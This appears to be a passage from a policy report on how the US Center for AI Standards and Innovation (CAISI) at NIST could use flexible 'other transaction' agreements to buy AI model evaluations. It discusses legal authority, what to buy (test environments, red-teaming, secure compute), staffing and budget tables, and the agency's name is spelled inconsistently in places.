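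Flexible terms also did not prevent Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Writing terms from scratch saves time only if both sides settle the difficult questions before they sign.

A testing body would also have to be careful about whom it pays. The Pentagon can buy from OpenAI without much difficulty, but CAISI has to judge OpenAI's models, so it should use its agreements to buy from independent evaluators.

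### NIST's own power

The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to let agencies across the government use these agreements to buy AI, because many still cannot. CAISI, which is part of NIST, already can. Section 10242 of the CHIPS and Science Act (*Public Law 117-167*, 2022) lets NIST sign contracts, grants and "other transactions" that its work requires, "on such terms as it may determine appropriate". The act is best known for subsidising computer chip factories, but this power covers all of NIST's work.

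NIST's section is far shorter than the Pentagon's law. It does not require a prototype, a nontraditional contractor or a competition, and it sets no spending thresholds. It also lacks two useful provisions. It does not say that NIST can follow a successful trial with a production award without competition. Unlike the Pentagon's law, it also does not apply federal procurement ethics rules to these agreements, so NIST would have to write its own protections into each one.

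The Commerce secretary must report to four congressional committees every year on when NIST used the power, for what purpose, why it was necessary and how NIST oversaw the work. The committees should therefore know how often NIST has used the power and whether CAISI was involved. Publishing the reports would show evaluators what kinds of work NIST is willing to buy this way.

The Commerce Department has a separate power for its semiconductor program under *Additional authorities*, section 4659 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, which lets the secretary sign other transactions and pay partners in advance. The program's best-known partner was Natcast, a nonprofit that the Biden administration chose to run a national center for chip research. In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick moved to take back up to $7.4 billion meant for Natcast, arguing that the previous administration had set up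 the nonprofit unlawfully.

Natcast was a multibillion-dollar institution, so its case is a poor guide to a contract for a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of tests. But an evaluation firm thinking of hiring staff for CAISI work would have good reason to ask what happens if the next commerce secretary dislikes the agreement. A small firm would be more willing to sign if the agreement included clear rules for ending it and payment for work already done.

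### What a testing body could buy

Test environments are the best fit for other transaction agreements. CAISI could post a one-page problem statement asking for, for example, a simulated hospital network that an AI agent would try to break into. It could then pay two firms to build small versions and continue with the better one. Each firm would have a definite product to deliver, and CAISI could use it to test every new model.

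Red-teaming, in which outside experts attack a model, suits these agreements less well if CAISSI needs it every month. GAO can hear a complaint that an agency misused such an agreement to buy ordinary services, and a standing red-team service looks much like an ordinary service. A one-year trial of an on-call team would be easier to defend. If the trial worked, CAISSI could move to an ordinary contract with agreed prices and place orders under it when a model arrived. Orders can follow quickly once terms are agreed. In the REAN deal, the Army placed its first order, worth $14.1 million, the day after signing the production agreement.

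Secure computing is the hardest to buy well. Renting ordinary cloud servers needs no special agreement because it is a routine commercial purchase. A secure place to run an unreleased model without its safeguards might justify one, because CAISI would probably have to adapt a commercial service. But Google and Microsoft both sell cloud computing and make AI models, and a developer might refuse to let its unreleased model run on a rival's servers. A flexible agreement also does not speed up security clearance. More than two months after signing with REAN, the Army was only starting the process that would let the company work on classified software.

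CAISI could use its freedom over terms to fix some weaknesses in its arrangement with Scale AI. An agreement could set a deadline for each part of a test and make payment depend on meeting it. It could also let CAISI leave if an AI developer bought a large stake in the supplier, as Meta did with Scale. An ordinary contract could include the same terms, but it would add many others that a small evaluator might not accept.

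### Staff and money

Someone at NIST with legal authority to sign would have to negotiate each agreement. The Pentagon calls such people agreements officers and gives them special training because they can't rely on standard clauses. CAISI could probably share an agreements officer and a lawyer with the rest of NIST, but its own specialists would have to do the technical work, since only they could tell whether a pitch made sense.

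That work is manageable if the problem is narrow. If three specialists each spent an hour on every short pitch and two hours on each of four presentations, a competition like REAN's, with 21 pitches, would take 87 hours, about two weeks of one person's time. With 132 pitches, as for the space network, reading alone would take 396 hours, or ten weeks. CAISSI's specialists would then have to supervise the winner, and AISI's weekly meetings with Pattern Labs suggest that this takes considerable time.

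Money is the tighter limit. IFP's cost model includes about $38,500 per employee each year for contracts and grants. The table uses that figure to estimate how many agreements the center could fund under three budgets, at two prices. The lower price is about $790,000, the value of AISI's contract with Hack the Box for simulated networks. The higher is $3.8 million, the Defense Innovation Unit's average award.

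| Annual budget | Money for contracts and grants | Hack the Box contracts it would buy | Average Defense Innovation Unit awards it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (Congress's 2026 appropriation) | $0.8 million | 1 | 0.2 |
| $27 million (president's 2027 request) | $2.3 million | 3 | 0.6 |
| $84 million (IFP's "equipped" center) | $7.1 million | 9 | 1.9 |

CAISSI could buy about one good test environment a year with its 2026 appropriation, however quickly it signed agreements. The Defense Innovation Unit avoided this limit because its military partners paid more than 90% of the cost of its prototypes. CAISSI could seek similar funding from agencies that need its results, such as Homeland Security for hacking or the Energy Department for nuclear weapons. CAISSI would supply the specialists and run the competition, and the partner would pay the firm. The partner would gain some influence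 over what CAISSI tested, so the agreement should leave the scoring and conclusions to CAISSI's staff.

AISI and the AI Office cannot use this American power, and AISI needs it less because its lists of approved suppliers already work faster. Both could still copy the five-page pitch where their procurement rules allow a short first round. This would take little effort and would help evaluators that are too small to write a full bid to compete.
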